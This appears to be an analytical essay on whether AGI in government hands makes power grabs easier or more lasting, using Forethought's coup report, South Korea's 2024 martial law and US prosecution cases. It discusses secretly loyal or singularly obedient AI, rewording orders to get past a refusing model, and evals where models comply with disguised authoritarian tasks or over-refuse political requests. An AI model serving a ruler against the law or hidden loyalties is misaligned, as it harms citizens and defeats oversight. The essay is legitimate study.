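# Adding AGI to state police, military and legal powers: does it make a power grab easier or more lasting?

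## What the argument says and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether it should stay in private hands or come under government control. Critics of government control argue that AGI is more dangerous in a government's hands because it would add to the coercive powers that states already have. States may lawfully arrest, prosecute, search, conscript, deploy troops and rule by decree, while companies may do none of these. We call this the stacking argument. If it is right, a head of government with AGI could seize power more easily than someone inside an AI company, or keep it for longer, or both.

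An AGI could draft an indictment, audit a ministry's accounts and plan a troop movement, each about as well as the person now paid to do it. Writers on the subject often mean a more capable system. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading companies developing frontier AI models, uses the term "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assume AI that beats the top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can also run robots good enough to replace soldiers. The difference matters because an AGI that only does desk work could take over the work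 of a prosecutor's office long before it could take over the work of a regiment.

In a power grab, one person or a small group takes control of a state, or escapes the legal limits on their office, without legitimate authority. For example, a president attempts a power grab if he cancels an election because he expects to lose it. One kind of power grab is a coup, a sudden and illegal seizure of the government, usually by soldiers, such as General Pinochet's overthrow of Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973. In a self-coup, the sitting head of government suspends or overrides the other branches, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he shut down Congress with the army's help. Backsliding is slower. An elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time, mostly by steps that look legal, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary after 2010 with a new constitution and new election rules.

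### The five premises

The stacking argument breaks down into five steps.

1. States hold coercive powers that companies lack.
2. Today the main limit on those powers is the number of people needed to use them, and how willing those people are.
3. AGI supplies the labour and need not refuse.
4. A government with AGI therefore multiplies a power it has, while a company must first build or capture one.
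5. So a power grab by a government is easier and lasts longer.

Hardly anyone disputes the first point. Labs have some leverage of their own, since they can cut off a customer, and Amodei points out that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people whom their products might influence. But labs have no legal power to detain people, so one that locked up a critic would be committing kidnapping.

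The argument depends heavily on the second premise. The law lets a president direct troops and prosecutors only for lawful purposes, so a president attempting a power grab needs subordinates who are willing to break the law. Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. Forethought's coup report adds that even a dictator depends on civil servants and the ordinary workforce, as well as soldiers.

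AGI need not refuse a leader's orders, but it might. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect developers, especially those who supply armies and governments, to face pressure to make systems that follow the law. But they worry that a powerful leader will overcome this pressure and get a workforce of singular loyalty, meaning AI systems openly built to obey one person or a small group above laws and institutions. The third premise therefore depends on whether a leader could get someone to build such systems, and it can fail if enough people insist on building something else.

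The fourth premise compares a government, which has force but needs AGI, with a lab that has built AGI but needs force. Forethought's coup report describes ways a lab's leaders could get force, such as having AI design autonomous weapons, hacking into the military's systems, or supplying the army with AI that is secretly loyal to them. These are large undertakings, and most are crimes. A government can get AGI through a contract, or through a law that compels the lab to cooperate. This difference in how each side gets what it lacks seems a better reason to believe the premise than the size of the state's powers. The difference would shrink if AI made force easy to acquire. According to the same report, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

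### Tried, successful, hard to undo

The fifth step is the conclusion, and people often treat three claims in it as one: that someone is more likely to try a power grab, that the attempt is more likely to succeed, and that the result is harder to undo. Any of these can be true without the others. Spanish officers held their parliament at gunpoint overnight in February 1981 and then surrendered. Venezuelan officers removed Hugo Chávez in April 2002, but he was back in the palace about two days later. Francisco Franco needed nearly three years of civil war to win Spain, and then ruled until he died in 1975.

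Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others. The likelihood of an attempt depends on motive and opportunity, and Forethought's coup report suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only if a clear opening appeared. Success depends on who can resist and what means they have. Durability depends mainly on whether the new ruler still needs other people after taking power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience less effective, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped with the coup.

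But that argument about durability applies to anyone who successfully seizes power, because a lab executive who has taken over a state also has its police and army. Even if the stacking argument is right about who is more likely to succeed, it could therefore be wrong about whose rule would last longer.

### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Amodei comes closest to endorsing the comparison between states and labs. He says he worries about those with the most access to AI, the most political power at the start, or a history of repression, and he ranks them by severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines AI skill, autocracy and a working surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. He thinks they need AI to defend themselves, but AI tools take so few people to operate that a government might get around the safeguards that stop its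 army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters come third, and AI companies fourth.

The companies rank low because, in Amodei's words, they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for a company to build, or would at least look very suspicious. Most of the countries in third place on his list cannot produce a frontier model, but he worries that they could seize the datacenters on their soil and run one there. He still ranks them above the firms that train the models, which suggests he gives state power more weight than technical skill.

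Amodei has an obvious interest in a ranking that puts labs at the bottom, and he concedes that it is awkward for him to write about. Anthropic has since gone to court against the Defense Department. But he supports supplying AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and he wants close public scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government, which is not the conclusion that would suit a lab best. The ranking is one informed person's judgement. He gives reasons for it but doesn't estimate how likely any of these actors is to attempt a power grab.

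Just over a year earlier, Hadshar and Davidson asked in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) whether the West should merge its AGI development into a single project. They expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, however many projects there are. But because the government's attention is limited (there is only one president), they expect fewer projects to mean closer integration. The merged project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the government and the project would become less independent of each other. The project would have no competitors with the skill to expose malpractice, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems widely. Without that pressure, it would be easier to maintain exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI.

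Designers could build safeguards into a single project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson think such safeguards would be weaker than real competition because they would rest on policy, which is easy to reverse. They had seen no convincing plan for stopping a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

They call the piece a rough research note, and their best guess, which they stress is very uncertain, is that centralization is "probably net bad". They list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a centralized project could keep foreign spies from stealing its models, or perhaps regulation would fail to stop several labs from racing each other recklessly. The danger of AI escaping human control might also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control below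 10%, and acknowledge that many others would put it higher. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

Forethought's 2024 note compares one project with several, whereas the stacking argument compares a government with a company. A private monopoly would raise many of the same worries about exclusive access, and having five labs would not remove the worry about integration if they all took instructions from one White House. The note adds a mechanism to the stacking argument: government control and concentration into one project tend to occur together, and each makes the other worse.

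Adam Thierer makes the free-market case much more confidently in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both outright nationalization and softer forms, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". Three of his four objections concern innovation, cronyism and international competitiveness, and they could all be correct even if nationalization did not make a power grab more likely.

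Thierer's fourth objection, about freedom of expression, is closer to the power-grab argument. If officials hold stakes in AI firms, he argues, decisions about model design and acceptable outputs become political, and officials can more easily penalize groups or ideas they dislike. In his examples, officials use an existing power as leverage. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' remarks about President Trump. The administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Both cases support the idea behind the fourth premise, that a government can put powers it already has to new uses. Neither involves anyone seizing a state, and Thierer makes no claim about coups in his R Street Institute essay. He proposes keeping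 AI development decentralized and dealing with its risks through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

Forethought's coup report, the study that deals most directly with coups, does not go as far as the fifth step. It names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and does not rank presidents above executives. It finds that the risk of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else, is greatest inside the labs. It does advise governments to avoid a centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Others reach the opposite policy conclusion, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued for a government-led AGI project.

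The comparison in the fifth step has one prominent supporter, who has a conflict of interest, and some related arguments partly support it. The earlier steps have wider backing.

### How far Washington controls frontier AI in late 2026

The US government has not nationalized the labs. In June 2026 Trump said it might take equity stakes in them and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By the autumn he had ruled out nationalization but said the government might still take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

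The US government's control over the release of new models has grown much faster. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to government tests of their models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until July 1. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely.

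Adam Conner sets out this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and argues that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The framework was still secret in mid-October, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked labs to pause work that might help break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them complied.

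The episode illustrates the first and fourth premises on a small scale. The Commerce Department used a trade power to remove a lab's best models from the market, which no rival lab could have done. A veto over releases gives a government much less power than commanding an AI workforce would, and there can be good reasons for it. VandeHei considers the NSA's conduct smart and proactive, and Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Conner fears that, under secret rules, an administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it early access to the newest models before an election, while refusing them to the Democrats.

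## Why rulers need people who can refuse, and what AI changes

The second premise of the stacking argument is that a ruler's coercive powers depend on the people who carry out his orders. Political scientists have argued for versions of this for decades, but they disagree about how many of those people a ruler needs.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, made the broadest version of this argument in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that all of a ruler's power comes from the obedience of other people, such as soldiers, police, clerks, tax collectors and railway workers, and that the ruler loses it when enough of them stop cooperating. His long list of ways to withdraw cooperation includes strikes, tax refusal and deliberate inefficiency by officials. On Sharp's account, a population can bring down a dictator without defeating his army if the army or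 the people who supply it stop working for him.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors think a ruler may need far fewer people. Their selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), distinguishes everyone with some say in choosing the leader (the selectorate, S) from the smaller group whose support he must keep (the winning coalition, W). In a military regime, W might be a few dozen officers. The leader pays them for their support, and a member who backs a rival risks being dropped later. The member's chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition is roughly W/S. If a dictator needs 50 of 5,000 possible supporters, that chance is about 1%, so most of the 50 will stay with him.

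AI could make W smaller. If it did the work of 40 of those 50 people, the chance for any of the remaining ten who defected would fall to 0.2%. The dictator would have fewer supporters to pay, and each would have more reason to be loyal. But he would then need the engineers who could retrain or switch off the AI, at least until AI could do their jobs too.

Tom Davidson summarizes Naunihal Singh's book on coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers dread fighting their own army, so each wants to be on the winning side and decides what to do mostly by what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson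 thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because those who prefer it can't safely find out that they are the majority.

Sharp's account suggests that AI must replace a great many people before a ruler stops depending on them, while Singh's suggests that it only has to replace enough to make the outcome look settled. As an example, Davidson says in the AXRP interview that if 10% of AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

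### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several later testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). He then sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so 151 members had to get into the chamber and vote to end martial law before the soldiers could clear it.

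In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), Yoomin Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, describes what the officers did. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late.

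Elsewhere, the military's counterintelligence chief ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers. His legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected. The troops who went took nothing, which a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) credited to their passive resistance. The army's 1st Corps stayed in barracks after its legal director advised that the order was illegal, but Won notes that other corps sent troops. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not help arrest lawmakers or find the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received.

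At the Assembly, citizens blocked the soldiers' way and lawmakers pushed through the cordon. The soldiers broke windows but fired no shots at the crowd. At 01:02, lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Eighteen of the 190 came from the president's own party, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The cabinet lifted the decree before dawn.

The soldiers would have had to keep out 40 of those 190 people to prevent a majority. The colonel's refusals delayed them by 40 minutes, but they still had 82 minutes between landing and the vote, so the delay alone can't explain why they failed. Few commanders openly disobeyed. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* describes field commanders who held off carrying out their orders because they felt bound to obey but did not want to violate democratic principles. The crowd and the lawmakers also did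 a great deal that officers could not have done for them by refusing or stalling.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is the hardest case to judge. He became famous for telling his troops to wait short of a bridge to the Assembly, and the defence ministry decorated him in 2025. Prosecutors allege that he first told them to leave their guns in the vehicles, take batons and remove people from the building. They date his order to stand by to around 1 a.m., as Yu reports in *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (2026). If they are right, he stopped his troops only when the vote was about to happen. By August 2026 the prosecutors had sent him for trial, and Bang reports their defence of that decision in *1차 내란특검 판단 뒤집은 2차 종합특검* (2026).

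The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026). The February court also sentenced the defence minister to 30 years, a former intelligence commander to 18 and the police chief to 12, as Hong reports in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (2026). The police chief received his sentence for his part in the insurrection even though he had refused to make arrests.

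The Supreme Court has since ruled for the first time that the declaration was an insurrection, though in November 2026 it overturned the former prime minister's 15-year sentence and sent his case back to the appeal court. That month a lower court acquitted the man who had led the ruling party in parliament, whom prosecutors had accused of obstructing the vote (The Korea Times' *Daegu mayor acquitted of obstructing martial law vote*, 2026).

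Amnesty International argues that forty years of holding officials to account shaped the refusals in South Korea in December 2024. The country's courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for an earlier coup, so an officer in 2024 could reasonably expect to answer for what he did. An AI system can't be imprisoned or lose a pension, so its refusals would have to come from its training.

### How a leader could get AI that obeys only him

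If an AI system loyal only to Yoon had controlled Seoul's airspace, it would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46. Forethought's coup report describes three ways a leader might get such systems.

One way for a president to get obedient AI systems is to use the authority he already has. He lawfully directs the administration and usually commands the armed forces, so he can ask for such systems without looking like a plotter. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders AI deployed throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure. He need not be planning a coup, since obedient staff are useful to any president.

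A leader could also exploit ambiguous law. Developers would have to decide how much legal risk a system should accept, and whom it should obey when two authorities disagree about the law. In one scenario, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A leader could also have AI write legal justifications that persuade other AI systems.

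Yoon still maintains that his decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority, and the Supreme Court took almost two years to rule that it was an insurrection. An AI system would have had minutes to judge whether the decree was legal, but the officers did not have to settle that question either. Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for, and Colonel Yoon said that a search needed a clearly specified criminal allegation. Developers could train AI systems to insist on the same things, so this route depends partly on what a government asks developers to build.

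The last route is hasty deployment in a crisis. Forethought's report says that war, or the threat of it, could push armies to deploy systems they have not properly checked, and that a pandemic or political unrest could let a head of state do the same under emergency powers. A leader might also manufacture the crisis. In December 2026 a Seoul appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for a drone operation against North Korea, finding that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

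### A hundred posts and one decision

Suppose an order needs 100 units to act, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose copies of one AI model fill all 100 posts. Copies with the same training will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so there is effectively only one decision. If there is a 5% chance that the model is disposed to refuse, the chance that all 100 comply is 95%.

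The table adds a column for an order that succeeds with any 90 of the 100 units.

| Who fills the 100 posts | Chance that all 100 comply | Chance that at least 90 comply |
|---|---|---|
| People who each refuse independently, 5% of the time | 0.6% | 99% |
| People who all comply if the plot looks like winning (a 50% chance), and otherwise each refuse 10% of the time | 50% | 79% |
| Copies of one model with a 5% chance of refusing | 95% | 95% |
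| Copies of one model with a 99% chance of refusing | 1% | 1% |
| Copies of one fully obedient model | 100% | 100% |

A fully obedient model removes the check that people provide when they can refuse orders. But a model that reliably refuses would be a much stronger check than people are. If a ruler has 100 human units and each has a 5% chance of refusing an order, about 95 will still carry it out. He would have no units to carry it out if they all ran on the same model and it refused.

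Human refusals are not independent, because officers watch each other, as Singh argues. The second row therefore keeps the average refusal rate at 5% but clusters the refusals, which raises the chance that everyone complies from 0.6% to 50%. The 0.6% figure thus overstates how well people protect a country against an unlawful order.

The last column weakens it further, because scattered refusals hardly hinder a ruler who can spare ten units. Refusal matters most in posts that nobody else can fill. Colonel Kim held such a post, since the helicopters needed his clearance. The 1st Corps was replaceable, and other corps went ahead without it.

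The model's advantage also depends on whether the ruler gets only one try. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time, and each rewording of the order has an independent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 rewordings works is then 63%. The ruler can try them all in private, whereas a president who tried the same order on 100 colonels would probably be exposed. Forethought's report also suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to the best AI could have it check in advance whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup, which past plotters have had to guess.

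### People often obey, and robots are not ready

A good deal of evidence suggests that people are a weak check. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander offered to excuse any man who did not feel up to shooting Jewish civilians in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942. About a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once, and more dropped out after the killing started. In South Korea in January 2025, weeks after parliament had impeached President Yoon, his security service obstructed the investigators who came to detain him. Yoon is serving seven years for that and related offences.

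If people would have obeyed anyway, replacing them with obedient machines changes less than the stacking argument implies. This seems to us a serious objection to the strong form of the second premise, that a ruler can do only what his subordinates approve of. It is less serious for the weaker form, that he can't be sure in advance who will refuse, because even a few refusals can make a plan go wrong, as they did with Yoon's.

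The other objection is that robots can't yet replace most soldiers and police. Forethought's report acknowledges that the kind of coup it describes needs AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every physical task. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But for tasks such as carrying a struggling lawmaker down a flight of stairs, robots' limited physical ability is a bigger obstacle than their price.

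But several of the people who obstructed Yoon did desk work, which AGI could take over well before it could replace soldiers. If AGI had done that work in South Korea, the troops would have reached parliament sooner and with better paperwork, but they would still have had to decide whether to drag people out.

### Do current models refuse?

In 2026 researchers began directly testing whether AI models refuse authoritarian requests. In March, for *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system or targeting critics. When he made the requests openly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

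Hall then hid the purpose in routine programming work, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for, though Hall had written the surrounding code to make that fairly obvious. Other AI models scored the answers, and he had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. Still, scoring errors could not easily explain such a large gap between the two conditions. The gap matters for government work because a clerk in a repressive ministry mostly sees small, ordinary tasks, as would an AI that replaced him.

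*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would gain power at someone else's expense. They refused 13.8% when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Many of the requests concern workplaces, markets or fiction, so the average doesn't measure how often models would refuse to help with a coup. With their reasoning switched off and partial help counted as compliance, the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

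One result was that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This is relevant to a government staffed by AI, where many orders would come from other machines.

A high refusal rate can also help a ruler. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused identical political requests much more often when they concerned China than a foreign or fictional country. Requests to help people organize were refused more often than requests involving only opinions, even when the organizing supported the government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the governments of restrictive countries, compared with 14% for permissive countries.

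*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when an illegitimate authority imposed them. Such a model might refuse to help a president seize power, then also refuse to help the people resisting him. The strong check in the table works only if the model correctly identifies which side is breaking the law. Proposals for law-following AI are partly meant to solve this problem.

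All these tests use models much as the developers supply them. Hall acknowledges that his tests can't show what someone with special access inside a government or a lab could do. According to Forethought's report, lab employees already get "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few safety guardrails. A president who obtained such a model would face far fewer refusals than Hall did.

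## Arrest, prosecution and selective enforcement

Prosecutors do most of their work at a desk. They read bank records and emails, look for a law that someone has broken, and draft the charges. AGI could do most of this, so prosecution would probably be one of the first coercive powers to grow.

A government can arrest people and hold them before trial. Its prosecutors can summon witnesses before a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in secret and decides whether the evidence is enough to charge someone. If witnesses stay silent to avoid incriminating themselves, prosecutors can obtain immunity for them, and a judge can then jail them if they still refuse to answer. Officials can seize property that they link to a crime, often without convicting its owner. The president can pardon federal crimes, including those committed for his benefit. In January 2025 Trump gave clemency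 to about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. South Korean officers had reason to expect punishment if they helped their president break the law, and a president who hands out pardons gives his own officers less reason to expect it.

A company's strongest legal weapon is the civil lawsuit, which can be frightening. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticized it, and a sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. But a judge can cancel a subpoena, and a company that wins its suit gets money or a court order and can't put the loser in prison. If the company finds evidence of a crime, it can go to the police, but a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

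England is a partial exception, because it allows private prosecutions. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office, a state-owned company, used evidence from faulty accounting software to win about 700 convictions, mostly of people who ran its branches. The courts presumed that the computers were working properly.

### More offences than anyone can pursue

In selective enforcement, officials enforce a law against some people and ignore others who broke it in the same way. Some of this is unavoidable, because legal codes cover far more conduct than officials have time to pursue. *Count the Code*, a 2022 study from the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, estimated that the US Code contained 5,199 federal crimes in 2019. Regulations create many more, and Trump acknowledged in a May 2025 executive order that probably nobody knows how many.

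In 1940, Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned that prosecutors had so many laws to choose from that they could nearly always find a technical violation by almost anyone. He said the danger was that a prosecutor would "pick people that he thinks he should get", a passage that a federal judge quoted in a 2026 ruling covered by Law & Crime.

Deciding whom to target takes staff. In a July 2025 trial over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics, Homeland Security official Peter Hatch testified that his office had been asked to look into more than 5,000 people, most of them listed on the website Canary Mission. He had to move analysts from other work, including counterterrorism, and they produced between 100 and 200 reports. With current AI, a handful of analysts could have drafted a report on each of the 5,000 within days.

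Mortgage records offer another example. In 2025 Bill Pulte, who regulates the large US mortgage companies, referred several of President Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over statements in their loan applications. One was Letitia James, New York's attorney general, who had won a civil fraud case against him. That May, Fannie Mae, a mortgage company whose board Pulte chairs, hired the data firm Palantir to look for fraud with AI. Fannie Mae said the software had found in seconds what took its investigators about two months. Pulte had already referred James by then, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the software to single out opponents. But a search of every mortgage in the country would produce a very long list of suspect applications, and an official would still choose whom to pursue.

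### If preparing a case took a tenth of the time

The US Sentencing Commission counted 61,678 people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 2024, about 97% of whom had pleaded guilty. The US attorneys' offices employ between 5,000 and 6,000 prosecutors, some of whom handle only civil cases. If 4,000 prosecutors each spend 1,800 hours a year on criminal work and together charge 60,000 people, they have 120 hours per defendant. A rough guess is that 90 of those hours go to preparation, such as reading records and drafting, and 30 to hearings and negotiation.

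The Pew Research Center found that 2.3% of federal defendants went to trial in fiscal year 2022. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 60,000 would go to trial. The table keeps the number of trials fixed because judges and juries would work no faster.

| | Today | Preparation ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation per defendant | 90 hours | 9 hours |
| Hearings and negotiation | 30 hours | 30 hours |
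| People prosecutors could charge in a year | 60,000 | about 185,000 |
| People the courts could try | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Share of defendants who could have a trial | 2.3% | 0.8% |

Prosecutors could charge about three times as many people, or nearly twice as many if preparation took up only half of the 120 hours, but the courts could try no more of them than before. The rest would have to plead guilty, wait, or see their cases dropped. Prosecutors would push for pleas, and AI would help them by finding extra charges, each of which would raise the sentence a defendant risked at trial. The Supreme Court allows a good deal of this pressure. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a prosecutor offered five years to a man who had forged a cheque for $88.30, and threatened a charge carrying a life sentence if he refused. He refused, and the Court upheld the life sentence he received.

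A president could silence his critics by prosecuting far fewer than 185,000 people. Suppose he has 1,000 critics, and a thorough search of one person's taxes, loans and business filings takes 450 hours. The searches would take 250 lawyers a year, and many of them might object, resign or talk to reporters. If AGI cut the time to a tenth, 25 lawyers could do the work in a year. Needing fewer willing lawyers seems more important for a power grab than being able to bring more cases, because a president can probably find 25 loyal lawyers in a department where he could not find 250.

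He may not need trials either, because an investigation requires no jury and can leave its target without a job or security clearance and with large legal bills. In *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration*, a tracker from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the harm "begins long before any verdict". PBS News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* (2026) reports that Trump's "grand conspiracy" investigation had run on and off for more than a year by September 2026 and was still issuing subpoenas after its lead prosecutor left.

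### What a defendant has to prove

US law forbids selective prosecution but makes it very hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles asked for the government's records on how it chose its cases. They pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 similar cases the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Before a court will order prosecutors to open their files, defendants must produce some evidence of both discriminatory purpose and discriminatory effect. To show the effect, they must point to people in a similar position whom the government could have prosecuted but did not.

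The government holds most of the records that would show selective prosecution. An AI search of every mortgage would make those records much more complete, since it would list everyone who made the same suspect statement, including those whom officials left alone. But a defendant would normally have to meet the *Armstrong* standard before seeing the list.

In a claim of vindictive prosecution, by contrast, the defendant argues that the government charged him to punish him for using a legal right, such as filing a lawsuit. Kilmar Abrego Garcia succeeded with this argument in May 2026. The administration had mistakenly deported him to El Salvador, he sued, and a court ordered his return. Prosecutors then charged him with human smuggling over an old traffic stop that had ended with a warning to renew his licence. Democracy Docket's *Judge dismisses DOJ's criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia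 as vindictive* reports that an aide to the deputy attorney general had told local prosecutors that the case was "a top priority".

Judge Waverly Crenshaw first found enough evidence to presume that the charges against Kilmar Abrego Garcia were vindictive. When the government failed to rebut that presumption, he dismissed the case, writing that the evidence "sadly reflects an abuse of prosecuting power", according to Bloomberg Government's *Abrego Garcia Wins Dismissal of US Human-Smuggling Case* (2026). He did not find "actual vindictiveness". WHYY's *Judge dismisses human smuggling charges against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* explains that courts rarely do, because that usually takes something like a prosecutor's admission. The presumption rested partly on timing and on what officials had said, so a more careful government could make it harder to establish by waiting longer and saying less.

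### The cases against the president's opponents

James Comey, whom Trump fired as FBI director in 2017, has faced three federal cases in just over a year. In September 2025 career prosecutors objected to charging him with lying to Congress, but Lindsey Halligan, a former insurance lawyer whom Trump had just put in charge of their office, sought an indictment anyway. The grand jury rejected one of the three counts, and Halligan then signed a new two-count indictment without showing it to the jurors, according to Axios' *Trump's DOJ purge backfires as courts toss Comey, James cases* (2025). In November a judge ruled her appointment invalid and dismissed both the Comey case and her mortgage fraud case against New York Attorney General Letitia James. The judge did not decide whether the prosecutions were vindictive, as both defendants had argued. The dismissals left the government free to try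 again, according to Fortune (2025). It tried twice in December to indict James, and two grand juries refused.

The second Comey case, from April 2026, concerns a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47", which prosecutors call a threat against the president. Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, finds the case comical but thinks it may well go to trial. In October prosecutors charged Comey again, over an alleged leak in 2016. They filed the charge without going to a grand jury because a ten-year deadline was about to expire. *Trump Is Trying to Indict James Comey for a Third Time* (Executive Watch, 2026) reports that a Trump-appointed judge seemed inclined to agree with Comey that only a grand jury's indictment could meet the deadline.

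Grand juries have been a stronger check than most lawyers expected. They hear only the government's side, and prosecutors need to show only reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. Federal prosecutors recorded only 11 refusals to indict in 2010. But in February 2026 a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders. In October another declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against Trump. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) describes repeated refusals over two years.

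In November 2026, a judge threw out a complaint that accused two former FBI officials of lying to Congress about Hunter Biden. He was "deeply troubled" by the mistakes and the rush, according to *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (Lucas, 2026).

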